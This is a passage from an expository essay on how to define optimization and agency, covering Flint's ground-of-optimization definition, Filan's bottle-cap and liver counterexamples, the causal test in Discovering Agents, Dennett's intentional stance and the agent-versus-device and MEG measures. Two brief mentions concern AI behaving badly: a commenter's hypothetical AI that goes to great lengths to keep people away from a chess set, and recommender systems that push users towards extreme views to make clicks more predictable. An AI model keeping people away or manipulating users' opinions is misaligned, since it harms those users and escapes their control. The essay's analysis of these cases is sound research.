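|---|---|
| −1 | The estimate settles at −√2. |
| 0 | The program stops at once and gives 0 as its answer. |
| 10 | The estimate falls to 6.08 and settles at √2. |
| 18 | The estimate jumps to about −5.2 and settles at −√2. |
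| 25 | The estimate goes to −37.3, then 170, then about −19,500, and keeps growing. |

Zero is the top of a hump between the two minima. The slope there is zero, so the program stops there as it would at a solution. Starting from 25, each correction overshoots by more than the last, like the badly adjusted thermostat. This happens for every starting value more than about 22.4 from zero. Increasing the step size from 0.001 to 0.05 would lower that threshold to about 3.5, so the basin depends on the program as well as the function.

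The value −1 is outside the basin if the target set contains only √2, but inside it if the set contains both roots. The definition allows either set, so anyone who wants only the positive root as the target has to specify that. The choice doesn't change how the program behaves.

Flint also claims that the final answer will be bit-for-bit identical with or without the interference, provided the program has time to converge fully. But the answers can differ in the ninth decimal place, because with this stopping rule an estimate approaching √2 from above stops slightly above it and one approaching from below stops slightly below. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint admitted that most numerical algorithms are less stable than he had claimed.

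He argues that the system is the physical computer, not the number x, because x is inert and studying it alone would leave out whatever moves it. On this view, changing the formula in the computer's memory is also a disturbance. Replacing the 2 in the gradient formula with a 3 sends the estimate to √3 (about 1.732). The program is therefore easy to retarget, though many other small changes to its code would break it.

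### Which systems qualify

According to Flint, the ball in the valley is an optimizing system. Changing its position or speed on the way doesn't stop it from reaching the bottom, as long as it stays in the valley. It is only weakly robust, because adding a barrier or turning the ball into a cube would stop it.

Adding a robot that is supposed to get the ball to the bottom keeps the target the same but makes the system more robust, because a capable robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping one critical bit might disable it, and flipping a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint thinks this second kind of change may point towards the idea of an agent.

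A tree in a sealed plot of fertile ground counts as well. It tends towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. The exact arrangement of branches will differ, but every arrangement with a full-grown tree belongs to the target set. Natural selection isn't the optimizer here, because it explains how such trees came to exist, not what makes this one grow. The DNA isn't either, because it does nothing without the machinery of the cells and the rest of the tree. Flint concludes that the tree doesn't divide into an optimizer and something it optimizes. For the same reason, he thinks the question of whether a person's liver optimizes their income generally has no answer.

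Flint says that billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system. If we move one ball, they come to rest in a different arrangement and don't tend to return to the original one. This conclusion depends on treating each resting arrangement as a separate outcome. If the target set is "all the balls are at rest", the system reaches it from any start, however much we interfere. Flint conceded to a reader that a billiard table does qualify in a sense. Another commenter replied that the balls' energy heats the table, and there are vastly more ways to distribute heat among atoms than to keep a ball moving. If we count arrangements of atoms, the target set is not small.

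Flint's essay is unclear about whether a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system. He says it is not, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one. But he later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, in which a system settles into a repeating sequence of states. On his account, the states in a limit cycle form a target set, so the satellite would have one.

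The first verdict is right, because a limit cycle in the relevant sense draws nearby motions towards it and an ideal orbit does not. The swing of a pendulum clock is a better example of a limit cycle. If someone pushes the pendulum gently, the clock's mechanism brings it back to its usual swing, although the clock may now show the wrong time. So Flint's definition seems to include the clock, which the 1943 paper excluded because its movement had no final condition.

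Whether a satellite is an optimizing system also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course is an optimizing system if we include the thrusters. In a low orbit without thrusters, drag from the thin air will eventually bring it down. One reader remarked that it then tends robustly towards being burnt wreckage on the ground.

The last of these cases is the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum disorder. Flint says it is not an optimizing system, or only an extremely weak one, because nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder. The target set has to be small compared with the basin, and here it is almost as large.

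### How small the target must be

That conclusion assumes we can compare the sizes of the two sets. If there are finitely many configurations, we can count them. But a ball can be in infinitely many positions in the valley, and infinitely many of those are within a centimetre of the bottom, so we can't compare the sets by counting. We need another measure of size, such as length or volume, and the definition doesn't supply one.

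If the definition only required the target set to leave out some of the basin, a system whose basin contained a million configurations and whose target contained 999,999 of them would qualify. In the comments, Flint suggests measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target with the size of the basin. This brings back the problems with weighting outcomes. A reader gave the example of a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 8 bits, 0 is one of 256 possible values. If it has 64 bits, 0 is one of about 18 quintillion, though setting the variable to 0 is no more of an achievement. The reader suggested that we might choose the simplest adequate configuration space, but admitted that people might disagree about which one that was.

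Requiring the target to be smaller than the basin also rules out the bottle cap, since the water starts out in the target set and a molecule outside the bottle would not go back in. But one commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once anyone disturbs the pieces. The AI might go to great lengths to keep people away. If we describe the system by the position of the pieces alone, the target and the basin are the same, as with the bottle cap, so the requirement rules out the AI too. Including the AI and the approaching people in the description might help, because we could then see the AI returning the room to a state in which nobody is near the board.

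Richard Ngo, another commenter, raised the goal of travelling as fast as possible. This goal has no target set, because a higher speed would always be better. Flint had noticed something similar about a person trying to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit. Ngo proposed replacing the target set with a utility function that the system robustly tends to increase. Flint worried that this would bring back the triviality problem.

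Ngo replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing happens in response, so it is hard to see what the rock could be robustly increasing. A utility function that gives every state the same value would fit, but so would a target set containing every state. Flint accepted this and became more favourable to the proposal, though he still wanted a way to say how strongly a given utility function constrains the system. The two versions seem to have the same weakness, because we still have to reject targets or utility functions that are too broad or contrived.

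### Solvers that finish in one step

Wentworth's main objection was that the definition requires a system to move toward its target over time. A program could find the highest point of 6x − x² by working out the slope, 6 − 2x, setting it to zero and solving to get x = 3. It never improves an estimate along the way, and if someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, it might well give the wrong answer. Yet it is an optimizer in the ordinary mathematical sense, because it solves an optimization problem.

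Flint answered that such methods are rare in practice. Software for solving equations usually relies on repeated approximation because the direct methods are often numerically unstable. Even the school formula for quadratic equations contains a square root, which computers typically calculate step by step. Wentworth replied that these loops solve subproblems. A loop that calculates a square root converges on a square root, not on the maximum of the whole program's objective. He thought this could matter for AI if a system used such loops for small tasks and combined their results in some other way, because getting the small tasks' goals right might not make the whole system's goal right.

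Another reader tried to fit the one-step solver into the definition. The memory location for the answer can hold anything at the start and always holds 3 at the end, so the basin is large and the target is small. But Wentworth pointed out that the same would be true of any program that reliably prints something, including one that just prints "3". The reader accepted that all of these would be optimizing systems, though not very interesting ones.

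That consequence is unacceptable. The two programs behave identically on this problem, and we can tell them apart only by changing the problem and seeing which one still finds the best answer. It is more natural to say that the one-step solver optimizes in the mathematical sense and that convergence is a different property. A robot that kept running the solver and acting on its answers could have both properties.

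### Attractors everywhere

Many simple physical processes satisfy the definition. Readers of Flint's essay suggested as examples a metal bar whose temperature evens out along its length and a large black hole drawing in matter at the middle of a galaxy. Flint accepted the black hole as an example, much as Dovetail accepts the ball in the valley.

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue in *A Matter of Time* (2026) that recovering an attractor is too permissive a test of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but in their view the cell differs because it produces and repairs the structures that keep it going. Their argument counts against inferring that a system has a goal of its own from the fact that it returns to a target. It does not count against Flint, who told a commenter that his definition was not yet a very good definition of agency.

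The reviewer who noticed the redundancy also objected, more practically, that if we worry about powerful optimizing systems as such, we have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from dangerous AI. The reviewer thought the concept left out learning, since an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Robustness captures part of this ability. Unlike a ball alone, a robot moving a ball can cope with a somewhat different world, such as one with a barrier it has never encountered.

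But ranking systems by robustness doesn't give the order we might hope for. If someone cuts a small piece off the metal bar, its temperature still evens out, while removing a small piece of an AI's computer may stop the AI altogether, so the bar is more robust by that test. Ngo similarly pointed out that flicking a switch to turn off an AI is a tiny physical change, but it ends the optimization completely. He argued that we can't measure the size of disturbances in an interesting way without already knowing which part of the system is doing the optimizing. This is a serious problem for a definition meant to work without the concept of an optimizer. An investigator can still specify in advance which disturbances matter, such as obstacles placed in a robot's path, and compare systems on those.

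### How long the tendency lasts

*Defining optimization* raises a problem with *ergodic* systems, which eventually spread out over all their possible states. Given enough time, such a system leaves any target set it has reached. Physical laws are often ergodic, so in this sense optimization would be impossible, even though we see it all the time. The page suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of the path a system takes.

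Flint considers the same problem for his sealed chambers. The builders finish the house, but eventually the power runs out, the house decays and everything becomes a uniform gas. He thinks ignoring this is no worse than ignoring a thermostat's eventual fate when we say that it controls the temperature of a house. To make the definition more exact, he suggests that we either assume that something outside the system supplies power or say that the system tends towards its target up to some time T.

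The second repair works if T is long enough for the system to recover from a disturbance but short enough that the system has not yet decayed. For most of the examples, a wide range of values meets both conditions. The square-root program needs about 1,300 steps from its usual start, so a limit of 100 steps would exclude it. A limit of a million years would exclude the computer, because it would have decayed by then.

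## Comparing the world with and without the system

Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so it can't be used to tell which part does the optimizing. A simple way to test a part is to remove it and see what changes. If a room is at 20°C with its thermostat and would be at 8°C without it, the thermostat seems to account for the 12-degree difference.

This idea leads to a *counterfactual* definition, meaning one that compares what happens with what would have happened. A system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores higher than it would if the system did not exist, or if someone scrambled its parts:

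difference = score with the system − score with the system absent or scrambled

Removing a system and scrambling it can have different effects. If someone removes a paperweight, the papers blow away, but hammering it into another shape doesn't change its weight, so the papers stay in place.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, criticized this kind of definition in 2018 and attributed versions of it to Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. Yudkowsky's measure fits the description because it depends on how improbable an outcome would be without an optimizer. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) fits it more loosely. Oesterheld wanted to state precisely an ethical theory that adds up how well the world satisfies everyone's preferences. His model world is a cellular automaton, which consists only of cells that change state by fixed rules. Nothing in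 this world is labelled as an agent, so he needed a way to work out what preferences, if any, a given pattern of cells has.

Oesterheld begins with what we might do on finding a very odd organism. We could put it in various environments and see what it tends to increase. But we wouldn't conclude that it wanted to increase entropy, because entropy nearly always increases whether the organism is there or not. He captures this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

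P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) ÷ P(s)

Here P(u | s) is the probability that pattern s has utility function u as its goal. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose s, and P(u) is how plausible u is as a goal before considering s.

Suppose a region of cells could hold 1,000 patterns, and 10 of them do equally well at u while the rest fail. An agent who wanted u would choose each of the ten with probability 1/10, while an indifferent agent would choose each with probability 1/1,000. If we start out 1% confident that the agent wants u and 99% confident that it is indifferent, finding one of the ten patterns raises our confidence that it wants u to about 50%. If 500 patterns did equally well, finding one of them would raise it only to about 2%. Oesterheld is therefore comparing a pattern with the others that could have been in its place, which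 is close to comparing it with a scrambled version of itself.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's better-known counterexample, which he credits largely to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. If the cap were missing, loose or full of holes, the water would evaporate or spill. If an open bottle would keep its water through a day in someone's bag only one time in 64, the cap scores 6 bits on the probability version of Yudkowsky's measure. But the cap is just a rigid object, and its designer is the one who wanted the water to stay in.

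Bottle caps are a particular problem for Oesterheld's formula. He treats "u is the goal of this pattern" as equivalent to "someone who wanted u chose this pattern", because it is easier to assign probabilities to the second. Someone who wanted to keep water in a bottle would choose a cap over nearly any other object of that size. The formula therefore makes "keep the water in" a likely goal of the cap, although only the cap's maker had that goal.

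The other counterexample is Filan's liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were absent or behaved very differently. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

The cap example shows that something can make a large difference to an outcome without optimizing it. We also can't infer a system's objective from what its presence increases. Even if a liver optimizes something, its presence increases many things, including its owner's savings and the local bakery's sales.

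### Attempts to exclude them

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, written ten years before Filan described the bottle cap, Yudkowsky adds the condition that no better description should let us avoid talking about optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. The cap fails this condition because "a rigid object of this shape" predicts everything it does. Filan accepts this, but he is uneasy about relying on the condition. He thinks a program that pursues an objective badly, in complicated ways, should still count as an optimizer even if anyone with its source code could predict exactly what it will do. Yudkowsky himself points out that a powerful enough mind might predict human beings as it would the moving parts of a machine, and it would be strange if being understood that well meant people were no longer optimizing.

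Filan chose the liver partly because this reply seems not to work on it. The liver's chemistry takes a long time to describe, while "it raises his bank balance" is short. But the short description is nearly useless for predicting what the liver does, such as how it processes alcohol or a painkiller. So a condition that requires good predictions as well as brevity is better at excluding the liver than Filan suggests.

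One reader of Filan's argument proposed looking at the steps between the system and its effect. The liver affects its owner's bank balance only by affecting the owner's health, so the reader would call it a health optimizer. But the liver affects health only by changing the chemistry of the blood, and it changes the blood only through particular reactions in its cells. If we always preferred the nearest effect, a chess player's objective would be to move the pieces. The reader saw this problem and suggested balancing nearness against the complexity of the description. That balance depends on who is describing the system. "Health" may be the simplest adequate description for most of us, while a medical scientist would find the chemical one nearly as simple and much more accurate.

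Another reader pointed out that both examples are products of optimizers, since a designer made the cap and evolution made the liver. Perhaps, then, a large difference shows only that a system is downstream from an optimizer of the objective. Filan answered that there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, but nothing that produced the crust was optimizing the number of Holiday Inns. Requiring that an optimizer helped to cause the system rules out the crust, which existed long before the hotels. That requirement doesn't settle the liver's objective, because evolution helped to cause the liver but wasn't selecting for bank balances.

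A more promising suggestion is that real optimizers succeed in a wider range of circumstances. Imagine a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, whose goal is to stay on its bottle. It would stay on even if people tried hard to remove it, while an ordinary cap comes off when anyone twists it. The contrast is convincing, but it depends on how we count circumstances. One objection is that boulders outperform people at many tasks under realistic conditions, such as staying in place through a century of storms. Counting circumstances has the same difficulty as measuring the size of disturbances.

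Another proposal requires an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and link what it senses to how it acts in a way that tends to improve the objective. The cap senses nothing, so it doesn't qualify. The liver responds to the blood but not to the bank account, which is a good reason to deny that it has a financial objective. It is less clear whether a bubble rising through water qualifies, because we would have to decide whether going down is an option for it. The proposal also abandons the original definition, since it depends on how the system works and not on what would happen without the system.

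Flint would stop asking about the parts. In *The ground of optimization*, he compares the question about the liver to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing" the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion.

The planet is a good analogy, because the orbit depends on both bodies and can't be attributed to one in particular. The car is a worse analogy, because most mechanics would say that the engine moves the car and the pump supplies the engine, and they could explain the difference. Flint is right that not every system divides neatly, but that doesn't show that none do. Someone who finds a dangerous tendency in a large system of people and software will want to know which component to switch off.

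### Optimizers that the comparison misses

The definition wrongly counts the cap and the liver as optimizers, and Filan later found an optimizer that it excludes, which he describes in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted the example from a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In the original, someone decides to shoot a man and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She seems responsible for the shooting, even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

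In Filan's version, he is playing Go, imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, unnoticed, and will take over if Filan starts playing very badly, dies or vanishes. Suppose Filan wins 70% of such games and Shin would win 99%. Removing Filan, or randomly rearranging his parts, would then raise his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points, so by the counterfactual definition he is optimizing for a loss.

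We could repair the definition by sending Shin out of the room before making the comparison. This gives the right answer here, but we would need a rule for what else to change whenever we remove something. That rule seems hard to state without already knowing who is trying to do what.

Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case, though perhaps only if his opponent is a weaker player. The room tends towards a win for his side, but with Shin standing there, it would do so even if Filan were asleep. The definition therefore doesn't single out Filan as an optimizer.

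One reply to Filan questions whether the example works. If he wanted only for his side to win, failing to let Shin play was a mistake that should count against his optimization. If he wanted to win by himself, or to have fun, he may have been optimizing very well. The reply admits that this defence runs into the triviality problem unless we insist on simple goals. The more serious difficulty is that Filan doesn't know Shin is there, so it seems unfair to use Shin's presence to judge what Filan is aiming at.

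The reply illustrates this with a second example. Alice has spent her life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her exhaustive but false proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, when it actually destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. There would be more paintings without her, so a naive comparison would lead us to conclude that she is trying to get rid of them.

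To avoid this, we could average over all the worlds in which Alice might have the evidence she has. If the button creates a painting in 99 such worlds out of 100 and destroys one in the other, each press adds 0.98 paintings on average, and the comparison gives the right answer. But we have to decide how likely each world is. If we use one set of probabilities for every agent, agents who started with different beliefs will seem to act foolishly. If we use Alice's own, we have to extract them from her, along with the concepts she uses to think about buttons and paintings. In the reply, this is the central problem. It also requires much more than the original idea, which was to remove something and observe what happened.

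### Changing what the actions lead to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, also use a counterfactual, but they keep the system in place and change the consequences of its actions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently.

They contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets the most profitable price would probably choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, so that removing it would release a lot of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They take from Dennett the idea that reasons move an agent to act, and they use this kind of adaptation as the evidence that reasons move a system.

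Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, as in MacDermott and colleagues' later paper, but here the floor is icy and the mouse doesn't see where the cheese is. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, or move the cheese so that it is usually on the left:

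| Where the mouse usually ends up | Where the cheese usually is | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side it chose | Right | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The opposite side | Right | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The side it chose | Left | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The opposite side | Left | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the changes will switch direction to match the table. A clockwork mouse that always goes right won't switch, although in the first row it does equally well and removing it would make the same difference to the cheese.

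The formal version of this comparison adds a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable in the causal graph. The ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the rules behind them, which here are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the probability that the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes either the slipperiness or the probability, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, the graph gets an arrow from the changed mechanism to the policy.

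The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. One way is to run many trials and make the change in all of them, so that the mouse can learn from experience. If the change is made in only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning, it has no chance to adapt.

Adapting isn't enough to make something a decision, because the response might have nothing to do with its consequences. So the experimenter also disconnects the mouse's choice from everything it affects. A mouse that was adapting to get cheese then has no reason to keep adapting. A similar test identifies what the mouse is after. If its position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, it will stop caring about the ice, which indicates that it only cared about its position as a way of getting cheese.

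This approach gives the right answer for the Go player. If someone told Filan that the rules had changed and the side with less territory would win, he would play differently, regardless of who is standing behind him. It also gives the right answer for Alice, who would stop pressing the button if someone convinced her that it destroys paintings. She might be hard to convince after a lifetime of false evidence, but that is a practical problem for the experimenter.

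The bottle cap, which Kenton and colleagues don't discuss, resembles their rock. If the bottle had a wider neck, the cap would fall in or sit uselessly on top. The liver isn't an optimizer of bank balances either. If its owner's employer began paying sick people more than healthy ones, the liver would go on cleaning the blood as before. In the paper's terms, its influence on the bank balance is incidental, because the liver's behaviour doesn't depend on how that influence works.

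A thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reward. Once training ends, the policy no longer changes when its actions have new consequences, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They think this is an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that gradient descent, the downhill method in Flint's square-root program, would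 be an agent with respect to the numbers it adjusts. Alex Altair replied that this is far from what people ordinarily mean by "agent".

The test can also reveal influence that an ordinary diagram doesn't show. Systems that recommend content may push users towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, and other colleagues had earlier proposed that such a system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. But if the model is built from data about past users, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the data, then the model, and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

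### What the causal test needs

The method provably recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best available policy after every change, the experimenter must be able to alter each mechanism at will, and only decisions can adapt in the way the method detects. Without such assumptions, the method can produce false positives. The proof is therefore good evidence that the method finds agents where they exist, but it can't show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent, because that is one of its assumptions.

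Someone also has to label the variables. In a comment on Zac Kenton's forum summary of the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey objected that the definition works well once we have divided a system into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but that this division isn't found in nature. To make it, we need to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes represent the system's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and how accurate an ant's beliefs about a coming battle must be before we say that it fights to save its queen. He thought the paper mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

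Everitt answered that repetition can provide the division. In an example from the paper, a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, and its policy in the second round depends on what it received in the first. If we omit the first round's choice and payout from the graph, an arrow remains from the payout rule to the policy. The reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt hoped to develop an account of "proper agents", which adapt without help from whatever made them. These would include humans but probably not ants.

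Repetition helps with a program that plays thousands of rounds, but the labelling problem remains for other programs, including Deep Blue, which was supposed to be one of the easy cases. If the chess authorities allowed bishops to jump over other pieces, Deep Blue would go on planning by the old rules until someone edited its program. If editing the rules counts as informing Deep Blue, it adapts and is an agent. If editing counts as building a new Deep Blue, only the machine together with its programmers is an agent. The definition doesn't determine which description is right.

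The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. The paper's example is a thermometer made from a blueprint. When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading, the method labels the blueprint as the decision and a correct reading as the goal. If the investigator leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the investigator leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the goal.

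Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody decided to make that thermometer. But it also means the method can again misclassify the bottle cap. Suppose an experimenter changes the width of the bottles and waits for the factory to respond. If the graph includes the cap and the water but not the factory, the cap appears to adapt, and the method labels it as a decision aimed at keeping the water in. We can avoid this by including the factory, but only if we already suspect that the cap is not adapting by itself.

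One reader of the *Discovering Agents* summary would have preferred the word "consequentialist" to "agent", because most people already have their own theory of what an agent is. Calling a training process a consequentialist would sound less strange than calling it an agent, but the results would still depend on the choice of variables.

Finally, the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. It draws an arrow if any change in consequences would change the policy at all. It draws the same arrow for a mouse that responds only when the cheese moves and for a person who would find a way round almost any obstacle. Kenton expects that merging detailed variables into coarser ones won't usually change whether a system contains any agents, though it can change how many. For example, some AI systems consist of a "critic" that estimates the reward from each action and an "actor" that uses those estimates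 to choose actions. A detailed graph of such a system contains two agents and a coarser one contains one, and neither graph shows how strongly the system pursues reward.

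## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

On this approach, a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal to it helps people predict what it will do. Unlike the causal test, this test allows for degrees, because some predictions are more accurate than others.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

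- From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature to trace what happens inside the machine.
- From the *design stance*, we follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks.
- From the *intentional stance*, we work out the best move, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it.

The first method would work in principle, but it would take an absurd amount of labour. The second had become impractical even for the designers of the best programs of the time, so an opponent had to use the third. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic, since the same person might take the intentional stance to play against the computer and the physical stance to repair it. He claimed only that people could predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really had them.

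Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. The stance works on people nearly all the time, and on most other mammals. Dennett also applied it to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Lightning probably fails the "in abundance" condition, because we can predict little else about it this way.

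Dennett argues in *The intentional stance* that goals are more than a convenience for people who can't do the physics, even if the stance is optional. He imagines Martians who can do the physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern, despite predicting every movement correctly.

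In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only centres of gravity are useful to science. On this view, a goal is real if it is useful in the way a centre of gravity is.

### When a mechanical account is enough

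We can explain why a thermostat closes its switch, whenever it does so, by describing the sensor and the switch. We could also say that it noticed that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help, but the talk of wanting seems to add nothing to the first explanation.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" for such cases. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to these episodes that isn't also found in behaviour unrelated to food. The explanation "it wants food" then groups together events that a mechanical account would treat separately. The thermostat's behaviour doesn't vary in this way.

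This explains well why goals are more useful for describing animals than thermostats, but it is a less convincing test of whether a goal exists. If physiologists found a single mechanism behind all of an animal's food-seeking, we would be more likely to say that they had found its hunger than that the animal had never wanted food.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation. A *device* follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An *agent* chooses actions that score well on some utility function, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds between the two and applies Bayes' rule:

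P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would behave in the observed way, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the same probability for a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, so there are 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules for responding to them.

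Suppose the triangle moves right eight times along an empty corridor, and each move is the only best one for reaching the magenta balloon. By the paper's formulas, D is 1/165, because a single habit covers all eight moves. A is at least 1/36, which is the 1/4 probability of having that goal times the 1/9 probability of making no mistakes in eight moves, averaged over all possible error rates. The odds favour an agent by about 5 to 1.

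If the eight best moves happen in eight different situations, a device would need a separate habit for each. D then falls to 1/65,536 while A is still at least 1/36, so the odds rise to about 1,800 to 1. This is a numerical example of Bennett's condition that a goal is a better explanation when it unites responses that otherwise have nothing in common.

Orseau and colleagues tested six paths, with these results:

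| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes course for another | Agent, if agents may switch goals | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
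| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct trip to the magenta one, because it was longer and harder and so left more behaviour for the goal to explain. The odds therefore measure how confident we should be that the triangle has a goal, not how competently it pursues that goal.

In the fifth case, the device description is the better explanation if we assume that an agent keeps one goal. Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals, with a probability that decreases over time. This seems reasonable, since people change their minds, but if agents could switch goals freely at every step, the agent description would fit almost any path.

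The choice of starting probabilities causes a deeper problem. In the most general version of the theory, each extra bit halves the starting probability of a program that describes a device, just as it does for a goal. One such program combines a general-purpose planner with a goal and does exactly what the agent would do. If the planner takes c bits to write, the agent description can be at most 2^c times as probable as the device description, no matter how long we watch. The bound may be too large to matter in practice, but it means that for an observer with unlimited computing power, "agent" is an abbreviation for one type of device.

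Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. But their model doesn't penalize agents for the computing time they spend planning, so this change could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for each bit of the goal's description. They don't justify the factor of two, which could change the result in borderline cases such as the thermostat, where "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room at this temperature".

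### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares the goal-based explanation with random behaviour instead of with the best device. A system scores highly for a utility function if we can predict its actions much better by assuming it pursues that function than by guessing at random.

The first step is to decide what an agent pursuing a goal would do. The agent may be bad at achieving its goal, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that is possible in the situation. For each level, they take the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it, because any less random policy would involve assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. These policies form the *maximum entropy policy set*.

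The score uses whichever policy π′ in this set best predicts the real policy π:

MEG(π) = maximum over π′ of E[sum over decisions of (log π′(action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of options))]

E is the average over the real system's behaviour. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

For a single decision, each policy in the set has the form:

π′(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all actions)

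The number β measures how rational the policy is. At β = 0 the policy is random, and it approaches the best policy as β grows. A negative β gives a policy that tends to choose bad actions.

Take the mouse that heads towards the cheese with probability 0.8, where cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1:

1. Setting β to log 2 gives a model mouse that also heads towards the cheese with probability 0.8, since 2 ÷ (2 + 1/2) = 0.8.
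2. The model's average log-probability for the real mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Random guessing would score log(1/2) = −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19 nats.

The optimal mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. The mouse that always goes left correctly scores 0.

We can also read the score as a rate of evidence. At 0.19 nats per run, it would typically take about 24 runs for the evidence to favour the goal over random behaviour by 100 to 1. For the optimal mouse, seven runs would be enough.

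### Scale, bounds and influence

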